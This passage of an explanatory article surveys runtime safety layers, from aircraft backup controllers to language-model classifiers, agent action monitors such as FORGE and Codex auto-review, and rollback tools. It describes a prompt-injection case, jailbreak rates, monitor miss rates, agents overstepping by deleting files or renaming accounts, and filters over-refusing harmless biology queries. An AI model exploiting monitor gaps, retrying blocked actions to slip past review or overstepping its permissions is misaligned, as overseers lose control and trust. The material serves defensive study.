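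The aircraft exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g. For this limit, Guardrails only capped the command, and the real control surfaces overshot what the simplified model predicted. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed as λ rose and fell, a milder form of the flickering in Simplex. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the motion by giving the backup more authority, but they preferred to leave the pilot some control. In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which none of the programmed limits covered.

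All 14 planned tests succeeded by the team's criteria, which is good evidence that the method works on a full-sized aircraft while a pilot opposes it. But the limits were imaginary lines in the air, so a small overshoot did no damage, and the tests covered less than two weeks of flying. Singletary is also the chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of technology.

### When the backup fails

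A backup controller can be unsafe when it takes over. Pulling up is the right response to approaching ground, but it could cause a collision if the aircraft is connected to a tanker or has another aircraft above it. Auto GCAS does not activate during refuelling, which prevents the harmful manoeuvre but also removes the protection.

When two dangers arise together, a backup designed for one of them may make the other worse. One solution is a combined system that chooses a manoeuvre to avoid both the ground and other aircraft. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that such a system costs much more and takes longer to develop. The alternative is to keep separate backups and deal with the most urgent danger first. An aircraft might then avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace, so designers have to decide in advance whether that is acceptable.

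A sound backup also fails if it starts too late. The car's module needed to be only a tenth of a second late to cause a crash, and a monitor that checks at intervals can easily lose that much time. Slagel and colleagues therefore include the interval in the switching rule. In their example of the oncoming aircraft, the drone needs √(2D/A) seconds to move sideways by the required separation D with acceleration A. If neither aircraft flies faster than V and the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, the policy may keep control only while the distance between them is greater than

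D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

With a separation of 50 metres, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² and a top speed of 20 m/s, the drone must switch at 250 metres if the monitor checks continuously, or at 270 metres if it checks every half second.

The hardest failure to handle is a sensor fault that affects the policy, the monitor and the backup together. If an F-16's navigation system reported the wrong attitude, a "wings level and pull up" maneuver could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A proof that the backup is safe doesn't help, because it assumes the attitude reading is correct. Auto GCAS tests the systems that supply its data and does not activate if it finds a fault. More generally, a module can check that each component is still sending signals and that the readings are plausible.

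If the F-16's system disengages, the pilot can still see outside. An unmanned aircraft would have only its policy, which may be relying on the same faulty sensor. A backup that needs less information is safer in such cases. Hsu and colleagues describe "eyes-closed" fallback policies, which must remain safe even if the robot receives no further observations of an object it has been tracking. Like the shields for late observations, these policies require larger margins, and they still depend on the last observation being correct.

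## Filters on what a language model says and does

A chatbot filter seldom needs a backup controller, because withholding a reply rarely hurts anyone. It needs a monitor to check text and a way to block the reply. The monitor is usually a *classifier*, a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all screen their models' traffic with such monitors.

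### One request through the filter

Anthropic trains its *constitutional classifiers* on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what the model may say. Under one rule in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemical weapons.

The first version had two classifiers, one for the request and one that read only the reply. But a reply can look harmless until someone reads it next to the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore describe a system that judges the two together. In the version they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a request goes through four steps:

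1. The model starts to process the request. As it does so, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a *linear probe*, a simple formula, turns them into a harm score.
2. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The user sees the text as it appears, and the probe updates its score with each token.
3. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, itself a small language model, reads the request and the reply so far.
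4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the total is too high, the reply stops there. Otherwise it continues.

Of 10,000 exchanges, about 550 reach the second classifier and about 5 end in a refusal.

The probe's estimate at token t is

p(t) = σ(W·ψ(t) + b),

where ψ(t) stands for the activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. This is very cheap. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

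Training the probe is harder, because each training label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to judge unfinished ones. Two exchanges may begin identically before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give their shared beginning a 50% chance of harm, although nothing is wrong with it yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's contribution to the training error by

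w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σₛ exp(z(s)/τ),

where z(t) is the average raw score over the last 16 tokens and τ sets how uneven the weights are. Tokens that the probe rates as harmless then hardly count, while a confident false alarm counts heavily. That matches the way the filter works, since a single flag ends the reply. The averaging keeps one odd word from triggering a flag.

This filter is what Ligatti and colleagues call a truncation automaton. It lets tokens through until it halts the run. It cannot take back what the user has already read, so it has to stop a dangerous reply before the useful part. In tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

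A slower check can be more accurate, but if it finishes after the user has read the text, it can only detect unsafe content, not block it. In *FreoStream* (2026), a flag from the streaming filter triggers a second model, which predicts how the reply is likely to continue. The system blocks the reply only if the second model also classifies it as unsafe. The two run in parallel to save time. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI also runs its "Safety Reasoner" alongside the conversation in some cases.

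### Catch rates, refusals and cost

In Anthropic's tests, the first version cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

For the newer designs, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The first row of the table shows their rebuilt version of the original design.

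| Design | Cost relative to the first design | Serious breaches found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

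The last design had the lowest breach rate, but one breach is too few to rank it above the two before it. At the third design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two breaches. The last design does cost much less, at about an eighth of the third's cost, and adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. Together, the three newer designs had less than half the first one's breach rate, although the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

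The 0.05% comes from a month of *shadow deployment*, in which the filter classified real traffic without blocking any of it. That figure covers every query the filter would have refused, rightly or wrongly, so false refusals made up at most one query in 2,000.

Anthropic's filters for more capable models have blocked far more. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter. In independent tests described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

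An update in August 2026 cut the biology filter's interventions by about 85%. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on cybersecurity, so the cybersecurity filter still blocks some harmless requests. The 0.05% figure therefore applies to one model and one set of rules, and other filters of the same type may refuse much more often.

### What the user gets after a block

The application that uses a classifier determines what happens after the verdict. The open filter *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and a category. The application can then allow the request, block it, send it elsewhere or refer it to a person for review.

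Developers who build on Claude must make part of this decision themselves. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops a reply, the developer's program receives the text written so far, the stop reason "refusal", a category and a short explanation. In an earlier version, Anthropic sent the stop reason without an explanation and left developers to write a message for the user.

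The refusal arrives as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. The program also has to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or the refusals will continue. The default action therefore depends on the developer's code, and the user may get a clear message, a blank, or a partial answer that looks complete.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's own apps usually send a flagged request to a less capable model, notify the user and label the answer. A flagged virology question to Opus 5.5, for example, goes to Opus 5. This substitution lets the filter be stricter, because a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of none. The apps still block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. If a user turns model switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

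The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a switch.

### Rules for an agent's actions

An agent's tool calls are harder to judge by their text, because whether a call is harmful can depend on what came before it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise an outside vendor's document, in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and then tries to email an outside address. Agents have good reasons to do each of these things, and only the combination is dangerous.

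Their system, FORGE, blocks the email by checking it against declared rules and a record of past events. The record is an *event graph*. Each message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. Users write the rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. Three of the rules for this example are:

- Tainted(e) ← UntrustedInput(e)
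- Tainted(e) ← DependsOn(e, e′) ∧ Tainted(e′)
- Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

The first two rules mark an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on untrusted input, directly or indirectly. Two similar rules track secrets. The last rule blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and a secret.

Before each action, FORGE goes through the same steps:

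1. It intercepts the action before it takes effect.
2. It waits until the graph includes everything the action depends on.
3. It collects the facts about the action, the earlier events and the identity of whoever is behind the request.
4. It works out what the rules imply. A "deny" overrides an "allow", and if no rule applies, the operator's default setting decides.

If FORGE blocks the action, it sends the agent the reason. A Datalog check on a finite set of facts always produces a verdict, and in one test half of the checks took less than a millisecond.

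The guarantee that an action never runs if the rules deny it depends on two assumptions. *Complete mediation*, Anderson's second condition, means that every relevant action passes through the check. Agent code that opened its own network connection would bypass FORGE. *Faithful observation* means that the rules receive correct facts, with nothing relevant missing. A missing dependency can hide a danger, while an extra one only causes unnecessary blocking, so FORGE treats each message the model writes as dependent on everything in the history it received. Once that history contains both an untrusted document and a secret, the rule above blocks every email to an outsider, including harmless ones.

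Facts can also go out of date. In an example from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, an agent checks a passport application and records that it is ready, but the user then edits a required field. The recorded check is still true of the old draft but no longer justifies submitting the new one. A rule can account for this if the record includes the edit. In one of FORGE's case studies, a coding agent may upload its code only if security scans have run since the latest changes.

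The guarantee also does not cover mistakes in the rules. FORGE can use a language model to translate rules from English into Datalog, but the translation may omit a condition, so someone has to check it.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions are planted to redirect an agent. All the agents in the table also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

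| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE, with rules about where each action and its details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, with a ban on consequential actions after any untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked every harmful call. Without these attacks, the 0.9% falls to 0.2%. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final written answer, which FORGE wasn't set up to check in this test. The protection is strong, but it stopped the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have finished.

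Blocking can also help an agent do its job. In simulated customer service for an airline, FORGE enforced the company's rules on bookings and refunds, and the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of the three did slightly worse. In a system that looks up drug labels, agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE. With it they made none, because after each block they requested approval and tried again. Their answers were correct in every trial either way.

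### Classifiers for coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI use language models to judge coding agents' actions because nobody can write a rule for everything an agent might do on a developer's computer.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages, which Anthropic tested separately. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about anything the first flags.

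| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user wanted, such as deleting files that were in the way. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, but they come from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

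Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic found that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files it can change and cuts off the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this process with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In a test with artificial cases, the reviewer caught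 90.3% of overeager actions.

Like Claude Code, Codex limits how often the agent can try again after a block. It interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The user can then approve a denied action for one retry. These limits prevent an agent from proposing variants of a blocked action until the monitor allows one, which matters when the monitor misses some dangerous actions.

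### The case for only blocking

The best argument for a veto-only layer is that its mistakes are usually easy to recover from. A user can rephrase a refused question, and an agent can look for another route. Anthropic estimates that a wrongly blocked action in Claude Code typically leads to a single retry. By contrast, a module that deletes a file or sends a warning by mistake may do damage that a retry can't undo.

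A veto-only layer is also easier to test and audit. It makes one decision about one recorded item, so engineers can run it on old logs and count false alarms and misses. They can also run it in shadow, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month, to see what it would have blocked. Engineers could use the same method to find out when a rescue module would have stepped in, but not whether the rescue would have worked, because the log contains only what happened without it.

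It also helps to have a separate reviewer, with no task of its own, decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval check as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer lacks that incentive, and engineers can evaluate and improve it independently of the agent. If the rules are written down, they can also be checked before deployment, as in FORGE, where users can search their rules for contradictions and ask under what conditions a given action would be blocked.

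Finally, a veto-only layer needs no permission to send, delete or pay for anything. An attacker who takes it over can let everything through, which leaves the policy as free as it would have been without the layer, or block actions that should have gone ahead. Blocking can still do harm if it interrupts a half-finished task, but the attacker can't use the layer to take other actions. Real systems don't always keep to this limit. FORGE can add login credentials to the web requests it approves, so an attacker who takes over its monitor may be able to steal them.

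### When there is nothing useful to block

The case for filters that can only block assumes that withholding a reply is harmless, which isn't true if the user is already in danger. Suppose a parent writes that a child has swallowed pesticide and asks how the poison works and what to do. A toxicology filter might flag the question. The danger comes from the pesticide, so withholding the reply doesn't reduce it and may delay first aid.

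Before the August update, Fable 5's biology filter often reacted to ordinary medical questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Those users still got an answer from a weaker model. In an app without a second model, a parent asking the same thing would see whatever the developer had prepared for refusals, which might be nothing.

A fixed message with the number of a poison centre would be much better. This is technically substitution, but a single fixed message is almost as easy to audit as a block. The parent would still have to phone the centre. A module that alerted someone else would need far more power.

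Blocking also works poorly when harm builds up over many acceptable steps. FORGE can stop the leak in the vendor example because the harm happens at one recognisable step, the email, and someone has written a rule for it. But an agent that screens job applications might reject older applicants slightly too often. Each rejection may be defensible, and the pattern appears only after several hundred. Blocking the next rejection would not reopen the earlier ones, and that applicant may be unsuitable. A rule that compared rejection rates could eventually stop the agent, but by then the agent would have treated many people unfairly.

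Test scores can hide this problem. In one test by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1% of runs, but a run counted as caught even if the rejected action came after the damage. The reviewer also never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox, where most of its steps take place.

Similar gaps can occur when an agent delegates work. Claude Code can pass part of a job to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so everything the second agent does may look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the first agent hands it over, and review the second agent's whole history when the results come back. By then the second agent's actions have already taken effect, and if the classifier finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the results.

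## Recovering and undoing instead of refusing

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent makes a backup and deletes the old database, which the monitor allows because the user asked for a move and a backup exists. The agent then runs a command to restore the backup on the new server, but the monitor refuses it because overwriting a live database looks destructive. The customer records now exist only in a backup file, and the company's website has no database to read from.

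Blocking the agent at any point before the deletion would have kept the database working, but after the deletion, doing nothing keeps the website down. The agent can look for another route, as Claude Code does after a block, but every way to recover the database probably involves a restore command. If the monitor keeps refusing, the software will eventually stop the agent and ask a human, who may be asleep.

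Filters already cut off real agents mid-task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched a public collection of failed agent runs, 58 of which came from Magentic-One, a team of agents under a coordinating agent. In 26 of these, the model provider's content filter rejected one of the coordinator's requests, and the resulting error ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The collection contains only failures, so these numbers don't measure how often filters interrupt agents in general, but they show that the code around an agent may handle a block badly.

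A module could have prevented the database problem by looking further ahead and blocking the deletion. After the deletion, it would have needed a way to repair the damage.

### Predicting whether recovery is still possible

Pandya and colleagues propose ReGuard as an alternative to guardrails that refuse. It predicts future outcomes and can also act. Like a robot's safety filter, it has a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule, but it is a small language model that reads a written description of the situation.

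Most guardrails learn from text that people have labelled as harmful, whereas ReGuard learns from what happens after an action. Its designers specify a *failure margin* ℓ(x), which measures how far the state x is from harm and is negative once harm has occurred. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart.

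The *safety value* of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have from then on if it does its best to avoid harm:

V(x) = max over all policies of (min over all times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(xₜ)).

If V(x) is negative, nothing the system does can prevent the harm. The states where V(x) is at least zero form the winning region described in the section on shields, although ReGuard estimates this region instead of computing it exactly.

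To judge a single action a, let x′ be the state it leads to. The value of the action is

Q(x, a) = min{ℓ(x′), V(x′)},

averaged over the possible outcomes if x′ is uncertain. The switching rule is then short. If Q(x, a) is above zero for the policy's proposal, ReGuard lets the proposal through. Otherwise it carries out the action with the highest Q.

An example with numbers from the driving test shows why the prediction matters. The car moves at a constant 10 m/s and can steer but not brake. Its turning radius is 12 metres, and it chooses a direction every half second, or every 5 metres. Suppose it is heading straight for the edge of the road and the policy keeps proposing to drive on. The car needs 12 metres of road ahead of it to turn away.

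| Distance to the edge | Distance after one more step | Room left if the car then turns | Monitor that looks one step ahead | ReGuard's rule, with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 15 m | 3 m | Passes the proposal | Passes the proposal |
| 15 m | 10 m | −2 m | Passes the proposal | Turns the car away |
| 10 m | 5 m | −7 m | Passes the proposal | Has already turned the car |
| 5 m | 0 m | −12 m | Blocks the proposal | Has already turned the car |

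The one-step monitor is right about each action, since none of the first three takes the car off the road. But it raises the alarm 7 metres after the last point where steering could have helped.

ReGuard learns Q by trial and error in a simulator. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and training turns those scores into safety values. The same numbers therefore serve as the monitor and the fallback policy: the score of the proposed action indicates whether to intervene, and the highest score indicates what to do instead. The training target is

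Q(x, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x′) + γ min{ℓ(x′), max over a′ of Q(x′, a′)},

with γ = 0.99. Setting γ slightly below 1 gives the immediate margin a little extra weight, which makes the repeated updates settle on an answer. For the driving test, Pandya and colleagues also built the goal into the value, so the fallback policy learned to finish the course as well as avoid obstacles. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card.

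### Results on the road

In the first driving test, each model steered the simulated car by itself at every step. The car had to pass two obstacles and reach the end of the track.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Controller given the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that controller | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
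| Language model trained on another model's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the controller that had access to the true state, even though ReGuard had only a text description. The language model trained on another model's judgments did much worse, probably because the judging model couldn't reliably predict which actions would lead to a crash. The general-purpose models in this test are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the gap between ReGuard and an untrained model may now be smaller.

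Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a safety module for three other language models, which drove until ReGuard intervened. They compared it with Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, which they retrained on 200,000 driving actions. The training labels recorded only whether the next step ended in failure, and the classifier's only response was to stop.

This stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but it got no more cars to the goal than the unguarded models did. The failure rate is misleading because the simulator ended the run whenever the guardrail signaled a stop, so any crash that would have followed wasn't counted. A real car at 10 m/s would have kept moving after the signal. ReGuard reached the goal more often than any other combination, with all three models.

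Adding a recovery policy to the stop-only guardrail barely helped, even when the policy had copied the true-state controller and reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own. As the table of distances above shows, even a good policy can't turn away if it gets control 5 metres from the edge and needs 12 metres to turn. A fallback policy is useful only with a monitor that accounts for how much time the fallback needs.

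ReGuard's monitor almost never rejected an action that left an ideal driver a way out, but it detected only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback would fail to keep the car safe. In the terms used for backup controllers, the monitor had learned the winning region W, but it needed the smaller set B from which the fallback could succeed. One remedy is to intervene when Q falls below a small positive number instead of zero, though this leads to more interventions.

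### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping test, the agent started with an overfull cart and had to bring the total below $50 before checkout, removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without any special training. The small model from which Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts out of eight is weak evidence that ReGuard improves on it. GPT-4o's result suggests that a general model can already recover well in familiar situations.

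In the last test, ReGuard could only advise. Another language model played a human driver, who either followed advice willingly or followed it only if it sounded urgent. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so the test measured how persuasively it could communicate that choice.

| Simulated driver | Advice | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the track |
|---|---|---|---|
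| Willing | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Willing | ReGuard, when its monitor detected danger | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Willing | Untrained model, at every step | 82.4% | 16.6% |
| Willing | ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | ReGuard, when its monitor detected danger | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | Untrained model, at every step | 42.9% | 56.7% |
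| Listens only to urgent advice | ReGuard, at every step | 53.3% | 46.5% |

The willing driver benefited mostly from hearing the right answer at every step, no matter who phrased it. Safety training mattered more with the reluctant driver, for whom ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. But a module that works through a person still depends on that person's cooperation, and nearly half of the reluctant driver's runs failed.

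ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and it needs a simulator in which harm can happen thousands of times. Such simulators exist for cars, but for the database, someone would have to build a copy of the company's servers where an agent could delete things and learn what happened next. A ReGuard trained there might learn that the deletion is dangerous whenever a later refusal could block the restore. Each ReGuard learns only one definition of failure, so a company that cared about leaks as well as lost data would have to retrain it.

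### Redirecting a conversation

A conversation can also go wrong gradually, even when each reply is acceptable on its own. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the Grounded Observer, a module that tries to bring such conversations back on course. A language model proposes a reply, and a separate observer checks it against rules before the user sees it. The rules can apply to the whole conversation, for instance by checking whether the model has repeatedly ignored signs of distress.

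One rule might be that a reply to a frustrated user must show enough empathy. Let f be the observer's estimate of the user's frustration and e(a) the empathy score of the proposed reply a, both between 0 and 1. Whenever f reaches a chosen threshold, the observer accepts the reply only if

τ − e(a) ≤ ε,

where τ is the required empathy and ε is the shortfall the designers are willing to tolerate. With τ = 0.50 and ε = 0.05, a reply that scores 0.47 passes, and the observer may suggest a little more warmth next time. A reply that scores 0.21 fails. If the designers reduce ε to 0.01, both fail. They can therefore enforce a ban on harmful advice strictly and a preference about tone loosely.

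After rejecting a reply, the observer tells the model which rule it broke and asks for another reply, up to a fixed number of attempts. If none passes, the observer can choose a prepared reply or activity that suits the situation. Only this ability to choose a prepared response makes it an initiating module, since asking for a new reply is still a block with an explanation. The observer can also use a prepared response when it has low confidence in its judgement, for example if it can't tell whether a remark is a joke.

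Ramnauth and colleagues used the framework for small talk, for autism therapy in people's homes and for calming pupils in schools. For small talk, it nudged the model with soft rules. In schools, it supervised whole activities as well as single replies. They report that in all three settings it limited drift into unwanted kinds of conversation. They don't claim to guarantee this, because the observer has to estimate things like frustration and empathy and may get them wrong.

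The observer also judges mainly the present and the past. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a mental-health agent that nobody would care if they disappeared. A reply suggesting rest is polite and contains nothing harmful, so a check of that reply alone may pass it, although it could end the conversation just when the user needs help. The researchers suggest simulating the next few turns before deciding, which would bring the observer closer to ReGuard.

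### Going back to an earlier state

Unlike a car, a software system can recover by returning to a saved copy of its state. The copy is called a *checkpoint*, and restoring it is called a *rollback*. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists rollback among six responses that a module could choose besides allowing or denying an action. The others are to pause, ask a human, reduce the agent's permissions, modify the action or defer it.

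AgentRewind, by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives coding agents a rollback of their own:

1. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace.
2. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it looks through the saved points and chooses one.
3. It writes a note about what it tried and why that failed.
4. The system restores the files and the conversation from the chosen point and adds the note.

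Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent had to satisfy together. They compared it with continuing from the current state, restarting from scratch, and using a veto-only layer in which a small language model reviewed every action.

| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 62.2% | 33.7% |
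| Carry on, with a reviewer that can block actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows where the difference comes from. An agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. The agent that carried on had repaired the library, but then ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting and overwrote the six files. The damaged files it later made to replace them didn't match the originals. The agent that started again got the originals back each time but lost the finished repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to before it ran the program, so it kept the repairs, and it used the right setting this time.

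The drop from 62.2% to 34.1% shows that unreliable vetoes during long tasks can sharply reduce how many a capable agent finishes, but it is not a fair measure of blocking in general. The reviewer had only 4 billion parameters, and the system also blocked an action whenever the reviewer crashed or gave an unreadable answer. The test counted finished tasks, not harm prevented, and the weaker agent finished no fewer with the reviewer in place.

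AgentRewind lets the policy decide when to go back, so it helps an agent that is trying to correct a mistake but not one following an attacker's instructions. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives that decision to a monitor. It saves checkpoints at intervals and examines each risky tool call. If it concludes that planted instructions caused the call, it blocks the call, restores the last checkpoint and takes away the agent's most dangerous tools. The agent can regain them after a period without incidents. Compared with no protection, the system reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% and successful attacks by about 42% on average. Those figures are for rollback combined with input filtering, action checks and tool permissions, so they don't isolate the effect of rollback.

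Going back also doesn't help if the agent then makes the same mistake. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs. In 35, restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. A language model made these judgements, and nobody has tested them by rerunning the agents. But they are consistent with AgentRewind's results, in which GPT-5.4 completed only 51.2% of its tasks without the note about what had gone wrong.

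### Restoring only part of the state

A partial rollback can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of its tasks, compared with 62.2% when it carried on without a rollback. The restored conversation no longer included the agent's changes to the files, but those changes were still in place. Restoring the files but not the conversation worked better than carrying on, with 65.9% of tasks completed.

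In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in five systems that developers already use. They ran 347 tasks on each, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from every run and looked for five kinds of mismatch.

| What goes wrong | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers approving a settings file, but the file has reverted to an unchecked template | 67.2% |
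| The restored parts come from different moments | The record shows that tests passed, but the code is from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list for confidential documents includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent's next attempt turns out differently | A random selection of tests misses the bug that the first selection caught | 67.7% |
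| The agent forgets something it did outside | It requests a second password for a cloud service, and the first stays active with nobody tracking it | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted a mismatch if it could change the task's outcome, whether or not it did, and many such changes would be harmless. The last figure is low mainly because few of the tasks involved outside services. An agent that makes payments all day would face that problem far more often.

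The results depend on what each system saves. Hermes and Cline, two agents that save project files, restored the files and the conversation to different moments in about 70% of runs. E2B saves an entire virtual computer, including its memory and running programs, and had neither of the first two problems in the table. But it could still restore an agent to a state that no longer matched the outside world. Even the wording of the saved state can cause this mismatch, because "now" and "the current state" mean something different after a rollback. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such expressions.

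Some of what needs restoring isn't visible to the agent. A server running a language model may save time by storing the model's calculations for text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which stored calculations from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

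A safety module that rolls an agent back should treat earlier approvals as expired. If a monitor approved a file and the rollback then replaces that file, the monitor has to check the new version.

### What cannot be undone

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. Like any rollback on the agent's own side, it can't recall an email, a payment or a password that has reached a stranger. In a simulated company that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Rewinding the agent's conversation would not have changed the account's name back.

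Repairing that requires a *compensating action*, which offsets an earlier action, such as renaming the account, refunding a payment or cancelling an order. Compensation requires more than a checkpoint does: a record of what happened, permission to act on the outside service, and a way to reverse the action through that service. Compensation also rarely restores the original situation completely. For example, replacing a leaked password doesn't erase what people learned from documents they read with it.

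Keeping the record accurate is hard because an agent can crash between taking an action and recording it. If it makes a payment and crashes before saving a note of it, it will restart without the note and pay again. If it saves the note first and crashes before paying, it will never pay. Wu and colleagues interrupted agents between the two steps in 96 tasks, which included payments, messages and changes to online resources. Recovery went wrong in 90 tasks when the agent acted before saving, and in 93 when it saved before acting.

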